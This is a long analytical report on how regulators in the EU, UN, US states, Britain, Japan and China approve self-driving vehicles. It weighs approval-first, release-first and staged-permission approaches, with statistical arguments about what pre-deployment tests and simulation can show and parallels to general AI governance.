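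The EU created rules for approving vehicles that need no driver before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows approval for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, travelling along a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver. The first use covers a robotaxi confined to part of a city, but none of the three covers a private car that drives itself anywhere in Europe.

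The EU's 2022 rules require most of what the UN later adopted, including a safety management system, scenario tests, credible simulation and reports from service. Remote staff may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes or tell the vehicle to stop, but may not drive it. The EU text is clearer than many others because it defines "unreasonable risk", a term California leaves undefined. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard is probably easier to meet than the UN's careful driver, because it is based on actual human-driven vehicles, but it can be tested with data if someone finds a fair comparison group.

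The EU also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type across the Union, fewer than the 2,500 vehicles a year that NHTSA's exemption allows Zoox. When the Commission wrote the rules, it planned to have requirements for unlimited production ready by July 2024, but it missed that date. In a written parliamentary exchange in May 2025 (Maran and Séjourné, 2025), it promised to lift the cap for automated parking that year and for the other uses by 2026.

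The European Commission made the parking change on 3 March 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Parking was the easiest place to start because the car may not exceed 30 km/h and faces few situations, so the rules could include concrete tests. For instance, testers put an object in the car's path behind a curve or on the upper part of a downward ramp, and the car must detect it, stop, and continue once the object is gone.

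Even here the manufacturer sets part of the test. The test object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies that size. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so it can refuse an unreasonable size. But if it accepts a large minimum size, a car can pass without showing that it would stop for a crawling toddler.

The cap has probably done little so far to keep European fleets small. In another parliamentary exchange, *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026), the transport commissioner Apostolos Tzitzikostas answered a question about why Europe lagged behind the United States and Japan. He called the cap the biggest remaining barrier in the approval rules but wrote that it far exceeded current deployment. The cap may still deter a company that wants to know it can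 expand before it invests. The more immediate obstacle he described is national law, because few member states have traffic rules that allow highly automated vehicles on their roads.

### National permission in Germany, Britain and Japan

EU approval leaves member states free to regulate how automated vehicles operate in traffic. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021, a year before the EU rules, and allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority examines the vehicle and issues an operating permit. The responsible authority in the German state then approves the operating area, after considering whether the vehicle can handle the roads and traffic there.

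A company that wants to run driverless shuttles in Hamburg needs the vehicle permit and Hamburg's approval of the streets. An EU type approval can cover the vehicle, but the company still needs Hamburg's approval of the streets, and if it later expands to Munich, it needs a new area approval from Bavaria. It must also appoint a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated system or approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. The vehicle's keeper must store specified operating data and give them to the federal authority on request.

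Most member states have no equivalent law. A company running trials in several of them usually needs a separate exemption from each country's rules. In June 2026, 18 EU states first signed a declaration that they intend to set up large cross-border test areas. By the end of September, 22 countries were participating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026). Around the start of December, seven EU states, including Austria, the Netherlands and Spain, asked the Commission for harmonised rules, according to the Albanian news site 24 Orë in *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026). For now, Europe is too coarse a unit for studying the effect of approval, because the same vehicle certificate can lead to service in Germany but not in a neighbouring country.

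Britain and Japan also approve the vehicle and the service separately. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation of the vehicle, and a licensed operator where nobody on board is responsible for the driving. Its safety benchmark is careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then. Japan approved Honda's Level 3 traffic-jam system in November 2020, and since April 2023 its prefectures have been able to license Level 4 services. The first service used a small passenger cart in Eiheiji, running along a former railway line at up to 12 km/h.

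### City permits and national approval in China

Chinese cities permitted driverless taxis to carry the public years before the national government approved any Level 3 car. Cities and special pilot zones decide who may test on their roads, who may carry passengers and who may charge fares. These permits cover particular fleets in particular districts and do not give a manufacturer the right to sell the vehicle to the public.

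Beijing gradually relaxed its requirement for a human supervisor in the car. In its pilot zone in the southern suburb of Yizhuang, the technology company Baidu and the start-up Pony.ai first ran taxis with a safety operator behind the wheel. In April 2022 the city let the operator sit in the front passenger seat, and in March 2023 it allowed the companies to run cars with no staff on board. This staged approach is broadly similar to California's, with local officials deciding when each step is safe enough.

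Wuhan moved faster, allowing Baidu in August 2022 to charge for rides with no driver or other staff in the car. The first permit covered five cars, in daytime, in a district of about 13 square kilometres. Wuhan later became one of Baidu's largest markets. Shenzhen passed a city law on intelligent vehicles, in force since 1 August 2022, that covers registration, commercial service and liability. It restricts vehicles without a driver to areas chosen by the traffic police. If such a vehicle is at fault in a crash, the owner or operator pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

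The Chinese cities are no better as a natural experiment than the American states, because officials chose when to open to self-driving vehicles and which companies to invite. China also publishes nothing comparable to the American data on individual crashes.

At the national level, China regulates cars as products, and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology must approve a model before a manufacturer can sell it in the ordinary way. In November 2023 the ministry and three others opened a pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 models, in which a carmaker applies jointly with the organisation that will use the cars. The first two approvals, both for Level 3, came in December 2025.

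| Model | Maximum speed in automated mode | Where the system may drive |
|---|---|---|
| Changan's Deepal saloon | 50 km/h, in congested traffic | Named expressways and main roads in Chongqing |
| BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S | 80 km/h | Named expressways in Beijing |

Companies linked to the two manufacturers run the cars in the trial, so even this approval did not open sales of Level 3 driving to private buyers. By then, passengers in Wuhan had been paying for rides in cars with no driver for more than three years. A dataset with a single approval date for China would miss nearly all of the country's driverless driving if it used December 2025, and would wrongly suggest that manufacturers could sell automated cars nationwide if it used 2022.

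China plans to replace case-by-case requirements with a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. The added detail should make assessors less likely to disagree. China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, so it will not have to accept another country's assessment of the safety case, and a manufacturer with a European approval will still have to satisfy the Chinese ministry.

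## Three positions on when safety should be checked

People disagree about how thoroughly to check a new system's safety before releasing it to the public. Some want approval first, some would release first and correct problems later, and others would allow limited use, study the results and then expand it. All three views have counterparts in the debate over general AI.

### Approval before use

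Supporters of prior approval argue that when a company's product can injure strangers, someone who answers to the public should agree to it first. A cyclist riding next to a driverless taxi, unlike its passenger, has not chosen to take the risk. The cyclist did not agree to the risk from human drivers either, but those drivers hold licences issued under laws that a legislature passed, and supporters want a comparable public decision about self-driving vehicles.

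The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, takes a similar position on procedure. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", a driver-assistance system, and the European Commission had to decide whether to extend the approval across the EU. In a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC objected that the committee voting on the extension meets in private, so outsiders could not see or question the evidence. It wanted a vote only after public discussions had reached consensus. Taken literally, that condition would let any determined participant block the vote.

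Supporters also argue that companies know far more about their products than the public does. ETSC attached nine questions for RDW to its letter. It asked for evidence that the system prevents crashes that compulsory emergency braking and lane-keeping do not. It also asked how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how RDW had assessed the overconfidence that can build up over weeks or months of use. A company has a strong reason to answer such questions if it cannot sell its product until it does. But RDW had checked the system before approving it, and ETSC still did not know the results. Under prior approval, the official who grants it sees the results, and other people learn them only if the law requires publication.

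The remaining argument is that a product in wide use is hard to withdraw, because owners have paid for it and companies have built their plans around it. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* explains that the law can make withdrawal harder still. If the Commission authorises a technology that existing rules do not allow, it must then start changing the rules to match. ETSC also notes that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates serious crashes, so a mistaken approval may take longer to discover. Its greatest worry about Tesla's system, that drivers will stop supervising it, does not apply to a taxi with no driver, but the arguments about disclosure and withdrawal do.

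In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes controls on general AI that would tighten as systems become more capable. Developers would first have to notify the government before training one of the largest models. Later they might have to submit a safety case, as nuclear operators do, and eventually get approval before training starts, as companies must for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. At a further "release gate", the regulator could refuse deployment or demand more tests and safeguards. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to advanced chips.

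Belfield wants checks to begin so early because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, whereas a carmaker can send a software update to its cars. To keep the burden small, Belfield would apply the rules only above a threshold of computing power, then commonly set at 10²⁶ operations, which only a few companies could reach. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms made computing power less important.

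### Release first, then correct

Supporters of the American approach compare automated vehicles with the drivers already on the road. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, made this case in two speeches in 2026. In *CES*, given at the Las Vegas technology show of that name, he said that automated vehicles will never drive drunk or distracted, and that their promise is "far too great to ignore, or worse, discourage or prohibit". If he is right, waiting does harm, because people keep driving and crashing while officials review the alternative. But the argument works only if automated vehicles are safer than human drivers or become so through use, and Morrison describes the benefit as potential. Automation would also leave some causes of death in place, including one Morrison lists, passengers who do not wear seat belts.

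Supporters also doubt that tests can find enough faults. Morrison called automated driving one of the most challenging engineering problems ever attempted, because drivers meet endless situations on the road, which human minds handle as they arise. An approval test can include only some of these situations. Morrison considers NHTSA's crash monitoring and recall powers enough to make automated vehicles regulated products.

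Rules written too early may also be built around the wrong design. The federal braking test, for example, is written for vehicles with a foot pedal. A company can ask for an exemption, but, as Morrison told the *National AV Safety Forum* in March, "reliance upon the generosity of a regulator is a poor business model". In its *2026 SAE Conference Keynote* (2026), NHTSA said it prefers performance targets that leave the choice of technology open. MEMA, an industry group, has pointed NHTSA to a precedent that keeps self-certification.

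American officials do want driving standards eventually, although Morrison told the March forum that no government had yet written any objective enough for American law. Transport Topics reported that NHTSA aims to finish its own before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also asked for some duties that apply to every company. A letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls for lifting "restrictive deployment caps" while keeping mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The disagreement with Europe is therefore partly about the order of testing and deployment. The Americans would use years of driving to help design the test, and the public would bear the risk of any faults that appear in the meantime.

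Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns against early rules for general AI. Some laws identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies then began to improve their models in other ways, such as giving them more time to reason before answering, and a threshold based on training can miss these gains. Even the word "model" in the Act may become outdated if the main risks come from agents and larger systems. Caputo concludes that "overspecification can prove a trap", but still favours regulation, mainly through transparency.

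Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers update their models almost weekly, so an approval can soon be out of date. Ball proposes overseeing the company and its practices instead, much as the Netherlands has proposed auditing how carmakers manage AI development. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

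Ball thus only partly supports the American vehicle regulator's approach. Joining Ball's plan would be voluntary, but the plan relies on checks by an outside body and gives up some liability. Ball also excludes self-driving cars from the plan, tentatively concluding that existing law suits them reasonably well. Ball considers software that anyone can copy without limit the harder problem.

### Staged permission

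Some regulators use early driving to gather evidence, and restrict it to limit the harm a mistake could cause. Examples are California's two test phases, the Level 3 pilot programme of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and NHTSA's exemption for Zoox.

Invented numbers can illustrate what the limits achieve. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles and a new system has four, though nobody yet knows the system's rate. Over 5 million miles, the system would have about 20 injury crashes and human drivers about 10. A system as safe as human drivers would have 20 or more only about once in 300 tries, so the regulator would have good reason to step in. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would produce this evidence in a year, with about ten more injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

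A fleet of 10,000 cars would drive the same distance in four days, but people would still need time to collect the reports, agree on the cause and correct it. If that takes three months, the small fleet will have two or three more crashes in that time, and the large one about 250. The main benefit of starting small is that it limits the harm done while people work out what went wrong.

However, small fleets provide little evidence about rare events. If human drivers kill someone once in 100 million miles, a system twice as dangerous would probably kill nobody in its first 5 million. A trial on dry, slow streets also provides little evidence about driving in snow or on motorways. An authority that widens a permit after a good first year is therefore still partly guessing about the worst crashes and about places where the cars have not yet driven.

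Supporters of prior approval accept some of this reasoning. ETSC asked other EU countries not to recognise the Dutch approval until there had been open discussion and there was safety evidence from Dutch roads. It also backed a call by Britain and Japan to pause work on further UN rules for driver assistance while countries gain experience with the systems already allowed.

For general AI, the closest counterpart is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in 2024. They call their approach "trust but verify" and recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that help governments learn. Developers would disclose more about their safety practices and testing, the law would protect outside evaluators and whistleblowers, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm after release.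 They think governments should not wait for such cases before acting, because simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries are also evidence. They also warn that early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse.

But Bommasani and colleagues do not propose staged permits, and they take no side on any particular bill. Their recommendations would give regulators the information that staged permits produce, but would not limit early use. If a developer releases a model to millions of people on one day, regulators will learn from harm reports what goes wrong only after the model is in wide use. A cap on the number of users, or a period in which only selected organisations had access, would be closer to California's permits.

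### Regulation and liability in Shavell's analysis

Economists have studied a closely related choice since long before self-driving cars. A government can tell companies how much care to take, or it can make them pay for the harm they cause and let them decide. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which works better:

- Who knows more about the risk, the authority or the company? A company that understands its own risks can choose suitable precautions if it expects to pay for harm.
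- Can the company pay for all the harm it might do? If its assets are small, the threat of a larger judgment adds nothing.
- Will victims sue? They may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to make a case worthwhile.
- What does each method cost to run? Courts deal mainly with cases where harm has occurred, while an approval system must also examine products that would never have hurt anyone.

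Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the ordinary accidents that courts have long handled, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses most of this argument in mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm if one happens. The best outcome for society is the x that minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

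x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue, y is the company's assets, and h is the harm an accident would cause. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the company pays for only part of the expected harm and takes too little care. A regulator cannot see each company's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average risk. That standard is stricter than necessary for safe companies and too lenient for dangerous ones.

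As an invented example, suppose one company could cause $49 million of harm and another could cause $289 million. Both can pay in full, and p(x) = 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Care by safer company ($m) | Care by more dangerous company ($m) | Average total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 6 | 16 | 23.0 |
| One standard, no liability | 12 | 12 | 25.0 |
| Liability only, victims sue 64% of the time | 4.6 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
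| Standard of 6 plus liability, victims sue 64% of the time | 6 | 12.6 | 23.4 |
| Liability only, victims sue 25% of the time | 2.5 | 7.5 | 29.0 |

When victims usually sue, combining regulation and liability works better than either alone. The regulator can also lower its standard from 12 to 6, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous company do more than the minimum. When victims rarely sue, the best policy is the standard of 12, and liability adds nothing. Shavell's general result is likewise that the two methods usually work best together, but if the threat of lawsuits is too weak, safety depends on regulation alone.

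In the basic model, each company knows how much harm it could do. Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, so a standard can correct for companies that underestimate the danger. But with new technology, both sides may know little about the risk, and the model does not include learning from early accidents. Staged permission is an attempt to deal with that situation.

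The people who hold the three positions rarely argue in Shavell's terms, so the table below infers their assumptions from what they propose.

| Factor | Approval before use | Release first, then correct | Staged permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The company, which will reveal it if sales depend on doing so | The company knows most, and driving on real roads will teach it more than an official's test | Nobody knows enough yet, and limited use will inform both sides |
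| Whether the company can pay | Not for the worst outcomes | Yes, from its assets or insurance | Yes, if the limits keep the possible harm small |
| Whether victims will sue | Not reliably, because the company holds much of the evidence | Often, and the regulator can order a recall when they do not | This matters less, because the authority can refuse to widen the permit |
| Administrative cost | Worth paying to prevent serious harm | Too high if every safe product must wait for review | Repeated reviews are worthwhile if each one uses new evidence |

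Robotaxis fit the release-first assumptions that companies can pay for harm and that victims can sue fairly well. Waymo and Zoox have wealthy parent companies and could pay for an ordinary crash, though a small start-up might not survive a series of them. A crash also usually leaves an identifiable victim and a vehicle with sensor records. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that the law on most car collisions starts with how careful the driver was. When a car has no driver, a claim has to focus on the companies that built and run it, which can also improve the software.

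General AI fits those assumptions less well. An essay in the magazine Noema points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed the coverage of any plausible insurance policy. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts, or nobody left to sue. Smaller harms can also escape liability. If a criminal uses a model to defraud thousands of people, each victim may lose too little to sue over, and may never learn that the criminal used AI.

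Checks before release can also help companies. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider new products that benefit society more than they benefit the innovator. Fear of lawsuits can keep such products off the market, so it may be better to set safety standards in advance and then reduce or remove liability for companies that comply. Ball's plan offers a similar exchange. A company that expects heavy litigation might therefore prefer an approval system to launching without approval and risking lawsuits.

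### The factual questions in dispute

Crash rates cannot settle whether a company needs public consent before it exposes a cyclist to a new risk. But much of the disagreement is about facts, and five questions matter most.

1. Do tests predict how a system behaves on the road? Prior approval improves safety only if the systems that pass are safer in traffic than those that would fail, or if preparing for the review makes companies fix faults. If tests predict poorly, approval delays good systems and lets some bad ones through.

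2. Do companies and regulators find and correct faults in time? Releasing first depends on a chain of steps: someone must report the problem, someone must recognise the pattern, and a correction must reach the vehicles and work. A software update can make the final step quick without speeding up the others. Staged permission depends on the same chain, but with fewer vehicles on the road while it runs.

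3. Do different rules lead to different crash rates? If one company's vehicles crash equally often under strict and lenient rules, the company's own engineering may matter more than the regulator, or the strict rules may have improved its software everywhere.

4. What does delay cost? The answer depends on how much safer the automated vehicles are and how much human driving they would replace. It also depends on whether approval was what held them back. If a company was not ready to launch, or traffic law prohibited the service anyway, the approval rule cost little.

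5. Does driving resemble general AI closely enough for the evidence to carry over? A robotaxi does one task within set operating conditions, most of its failures are visible and local, and its operator can stop the fleet. A general AI system can do many tasks for people its developer never meets, and a stolen copy stays beyond the developer's control. If its worst failures are hidden or very large, a good record of correcting cars after release would not show that the same approach is safe for AI. Nor would successful road tests show that a developer can test a model whose uses nobody has listed.

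## Whether tests before approval can show that a system is safe

Extensive test driving before approval can show reasonably well how often a system has minor crashes, but measuring how often it causes deaths would take far more driving than any company could do before launch.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has driven n miles without killing anyone. Its death rate may still be high, because a dangerous system can have a lucky run. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of n miles without a death is

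(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Statisticians usually rule out any value of r that would give such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The highest rate still consistent with the record is therefore

r = 3/n

Under the rule of three, a company whose system has driven 3 million miles without a death can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the system kills fewer than one person per million miles. That upper limit is about 90 times the average American death rate per mile.

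The same formula gives the distance a system must drive without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, applied it to the US death rate for 2013 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The table repeats the calculation with newer death rates from two 2026 NHTSA publications, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* and *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

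| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 |
| US deaths, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 |
| US deaths, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 |
| Arizona deaths, first quarter of 2026 | 1.55 | 193 |
| California deaths, first quarter of 2026 | 1.13 | 265 |
| US reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 |
| US reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 |

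The test takes longer as human drivers become safer. The 2026 figure probably exaggerates this effect a little because it leaves out the second half of the year, which is usually deadlier, so the full-year rate for 2025 is a fairer benchmark. The choice of state matters more. A company would need 72 million fewer miles to show that its system matches Arizona's drivers than to show that it matches California's, because more people die per mile in Arizona.

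Good systems would usually fail this test too. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A system would need a death rate about a quarter of the human one to have an even chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

California's two test phases for ordinary cars add up to 100,000 miles. If nobody is hurt in that distance, the rule of three shows only that the injury rate is less than about 39 times the rate for human drivers. Without a safety driver, the rate could be above even that limit, because the safety driver may have prevented some crashes in the first phase.

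### Showing an improvement

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. A system 20 per cent safer than human drivers will still be involved in fatal crashes, so researchers have to distinguish its death count from that of human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, they would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the safer system. But a count that averages 43 often comes out ten higher or lower by chance, so a study of that size would detect the improvement only about half the time.

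To detect it 80 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence, Kalra and Paddock use

n = r_s × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (r_h − r_s)]²

where r_h is the human death rate and r_s is the system's. The result is about 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are very expensive to prove. For a 5 per cent improvement, the answer is 215 billion miles.

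Detecting a 20 per cent improvement takes much less driving for more common events, at 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, according to company figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). That is enough to study injuries, but Waymo drove these miles while operating on public roads, so no authority could have asked for them before letting it start.

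### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Approval authorities therefore rely on other evidence, and each kind replaces miles with an assumption.

| Evidence | Why it needs fewer miles | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Testers stage the dangerous moments and skip the uneventful driving between them | The list includes the situations in which this system would crash |
| Simulation | A computer can run thousands of hazards without hurting anyone | The system would crash in the same situations on a real road |
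| Audits of the company | Auditors examine how engineers find and correct hazards, without waiting for crashes | Companies with good procedures build safer systems |
| Stand-ins for crashes, such as hard braking and near misses | These events are much more common than deaths | Near misses predict deaths as well for software as for human drivers |

The assumption about near misses is doubtful, because software can fail in ways that people rarely do. A system that keeps long gaps and brakes gently could have very few near misses and still not recognise a person lying in the road.

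In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, combine scenario tests with simulation. The scenario tests resemble a driving-licence test and check a fixed list of skills at several levels of difficulty. The simulation covers whole trips through traffic. It estimates a crash rate and can reveal dangers not covered by the list.

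Ordinary simulated traffic would be almost as uneventful as real traffic, so the researchers make dangerous manoeuvres more common and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles of real traffic and the simulator stages it once in 10 miles. Each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. In general, the weight is p/q, where p is the probability of the event in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulator. The method saves a great deal of computing, but an error in p will make the estimated crash rate wrong.

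*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system passed 6 of 14 competencies. In simulation, it hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of attempts and collided with oncoming vehicles that drifted into its lane in 71 per cent. On simulated trips, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

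To check the simulator, the team compared the crash rate of its simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate of 3.00 in Michigan's records. This check is necessary, but it validates the surrounding traffic, not the simulated version of Autoware. *TeraSim* (2025) reports an earlier test with the same simulator that gave the software perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so it could not reveal failures of the cameras or other sensors. That test found a crash rate about 2,000 times the human one. More than half of the drop from 2,000 to the newer test's 1,000 comes from using a different human benchmark. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for a system this bad, but it could determine whether a much better system counts as safer than human drivers.

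Scenario tests have their own sample-size problem. Autoware passed the cut-in test with no collisions in 36 cases, each run three times. By the rule of three, a system with that record could still crash in about 3 per cent of such cut-ins if all 108 runs were independent, or 8 per cent if repeating a case adds no information. The 14 competencies correspond to crash types that made up 63 per cent of crashes in the surrounding county. Those crashes mostly involved human drivers, and an automated system may crash in other ways.

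### How well simulation predicts the road

The best results for simulation come from ordinary driving. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, reconstructed 138 real drives through intersections and 75 along curving roads in a simulator. They compared how close the car came to other vehicles and how well it kept to the centre of its lane. For both measures, the correlation between the real and simulated values was above 0.9.

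With a correlation that high, researchers can use simulated drives to make an estimate from a few real drives more precise. If the correlation is ρ, unlimited simulation can reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original size, or 19 per cent when ρ is 0.9. In the intersection test, 138 real drives plus simulation gave as precise an estimate of average distance as 807 real drives alone.

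The benefit disappears when the correlation is weak. For a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real errors in following speed commands. In another experiment, they compared a driving simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths with one in which the other cars react. At intersections, the correlation between the two in how often the car came within a second of a collision was about 0.43, even though both were simulations. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and may miss safety-critical problems. A good match on lane-keeping is therefore weak evidence that the simulator would reveal a fatal crash.

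Most research on simulation has not directly tested whether its pass-or-fail results match results on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Only 37 tested a complete driving system, and only 26 reported collision rates. More of them, 107, compared sensor data or perception, for example whether an object detector performs as well on simulated pictures as on real ones. The researchers warn that a simulator that is too easy creates false confidence, while one that is unrealistic in other ways can produce failures that never happen on the road. They also caution that making a simulation more realistic does not by itself show that its pass-or-fail results match reality.

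Road users are also hard to simulate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated crashes represent people's behaviour, vehicle movements and the mix of situations. Real drivers brake and swerve in many ways before a collision. The system being tested will look less safe than it is if simulated drivers don't react, and safer than it is if they react too well.

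Some developers use a cheaper check, scoring a system's decisions on recorded data without letting it drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a score that gives extra weight to moments when the system is uncertain. Overall, this score predicted driving performance in simulation better than the alternatives did. In real driving, it was the best predictor of success rate and the second-best predictor of a broader driving score. Such a score can help engineers choose between two versions of their software, but an authority cannot learn from it how many people either version would injure.

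### What happens after a software update

An approval covers the system that the authority examined, but companies often change their software afterwards. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess whether each software update affects anything that an approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must ask for an extension or a new approval. The manufacturer therefore makes the initial judgement, although authorities examine its procedure. California instead lists seven kinds of change that need a modified permit. Updates need no approval in US states that do not require approval of the driving software.

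Minor updates are hard to identify when the software is a trained AI model. A company might retrain its system to recognise overturned lorries and unintentionally change how it responds to cyclists, because the same numerical weights affect both. Ullrich and colleagues argue that adapting a trained model makes earlier validation obsolete, so the finished version needs new evidence.

Whether safety evidence can be renewed after an update depends on its type. Engineers can rerun a library of simulated scenarios within days and repeat the track tests with more effort, but they cannot repeat 100 million miles of road driving. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. That assumption is false after any significant update.

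Insurers have the same difficulty. Jang calls each software release "a discontinuous change in the insured risk" and notes that even 116 million Waymo miles are sparse data once divided among software versions, cities and periods. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of those miles and one had caused no deaths, the rule of three would show only that its death rate was less than about 24 times the human average.

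Discarding all the miles driven before a software update would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. Jang's model offers a compromise by estimating a city's crash rate partly from its own record, with a weight of 12 to 46 per cent, and partly from other evidence. This predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately, and the model can treat software versions in a similar way. But the old record cannot reveal faults that the update introduced, which is where evidence matters most.

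Fully reviewing every update would also delay fixes for faults found in vehicles already on the road. This is one argument for the Dutch proposal to audit how companies manage AI development instead.

### What tests can rule out

Defenders of approval can accept all of this and still argue that tests keep very bad systems off the road. Showing that a system is terrible does take much less driving than showing that it is good. A system that crashed 20 times as often as Michigan's human drivers would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one crash in the 50,000 driverless miles that California requires. Autoware, at its simulated crash rate, would have about 150 crashes over that distance. But a system that crashed twice as often as the human drivers would have a 74 per cent chance of finishing without a crash.

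Scenario tests can screen out the worst systems without exposing the public to them, and the scenarios don't have to be unusual. Part I of the Mcity study cites research finding that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened in unremarkable conditions. Tests also lead to specific corrections. After the Mcity team reported that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, its developers fixed the problem. Keeping bad systems out may also protect good ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from one crash by an unready system could stop the whole industry.

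The documents that approval requires are useful even when they prove little about rare harm. In a safety case, the company commits to specific claims, such as how far away its sensors can detect a partly hidden pedestrian. If a crash later contradicts one of these claims, investigators know which part of the argument failed and can ask where else the company relied on it. Without such a record, they have to reconstruct the company's reasoning after the crash.

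It is less clear how much official tests add to a company's own. Autoware is research software, and the Mcity team acknowledges that it may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. An experienced company would probably find faults this severe before applying for approval, so official tests are likely to matter most for new or careless companies and much less for the market leader.

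The most useful study would compare several systems' results in the same approval tests with their later crash rates on the road. None of the research described here does that. Until a study does, approval is good evidence that a system is not grossly dangerous but weak evidence that it is safer than a human driver. A system with twice the death rate of human drivers could pass every kind of test described above. Kalra and Paddock expected such uncertainty to remain, and in 2016 they recommended pilot projects and rules that authorities revise at scheduled reviews, an approach close to staged permission.

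## Tesla's assisted driving in the EU: one Dutch approval and twelve countries

Twelve EU countries began letting drivers use the same Tesla system on different dates between April and November 2026. The eligible cars and the underlying approval were the same in every country, so this is closer to a clean staggered rollout than anything in the American states or Chinese cities.
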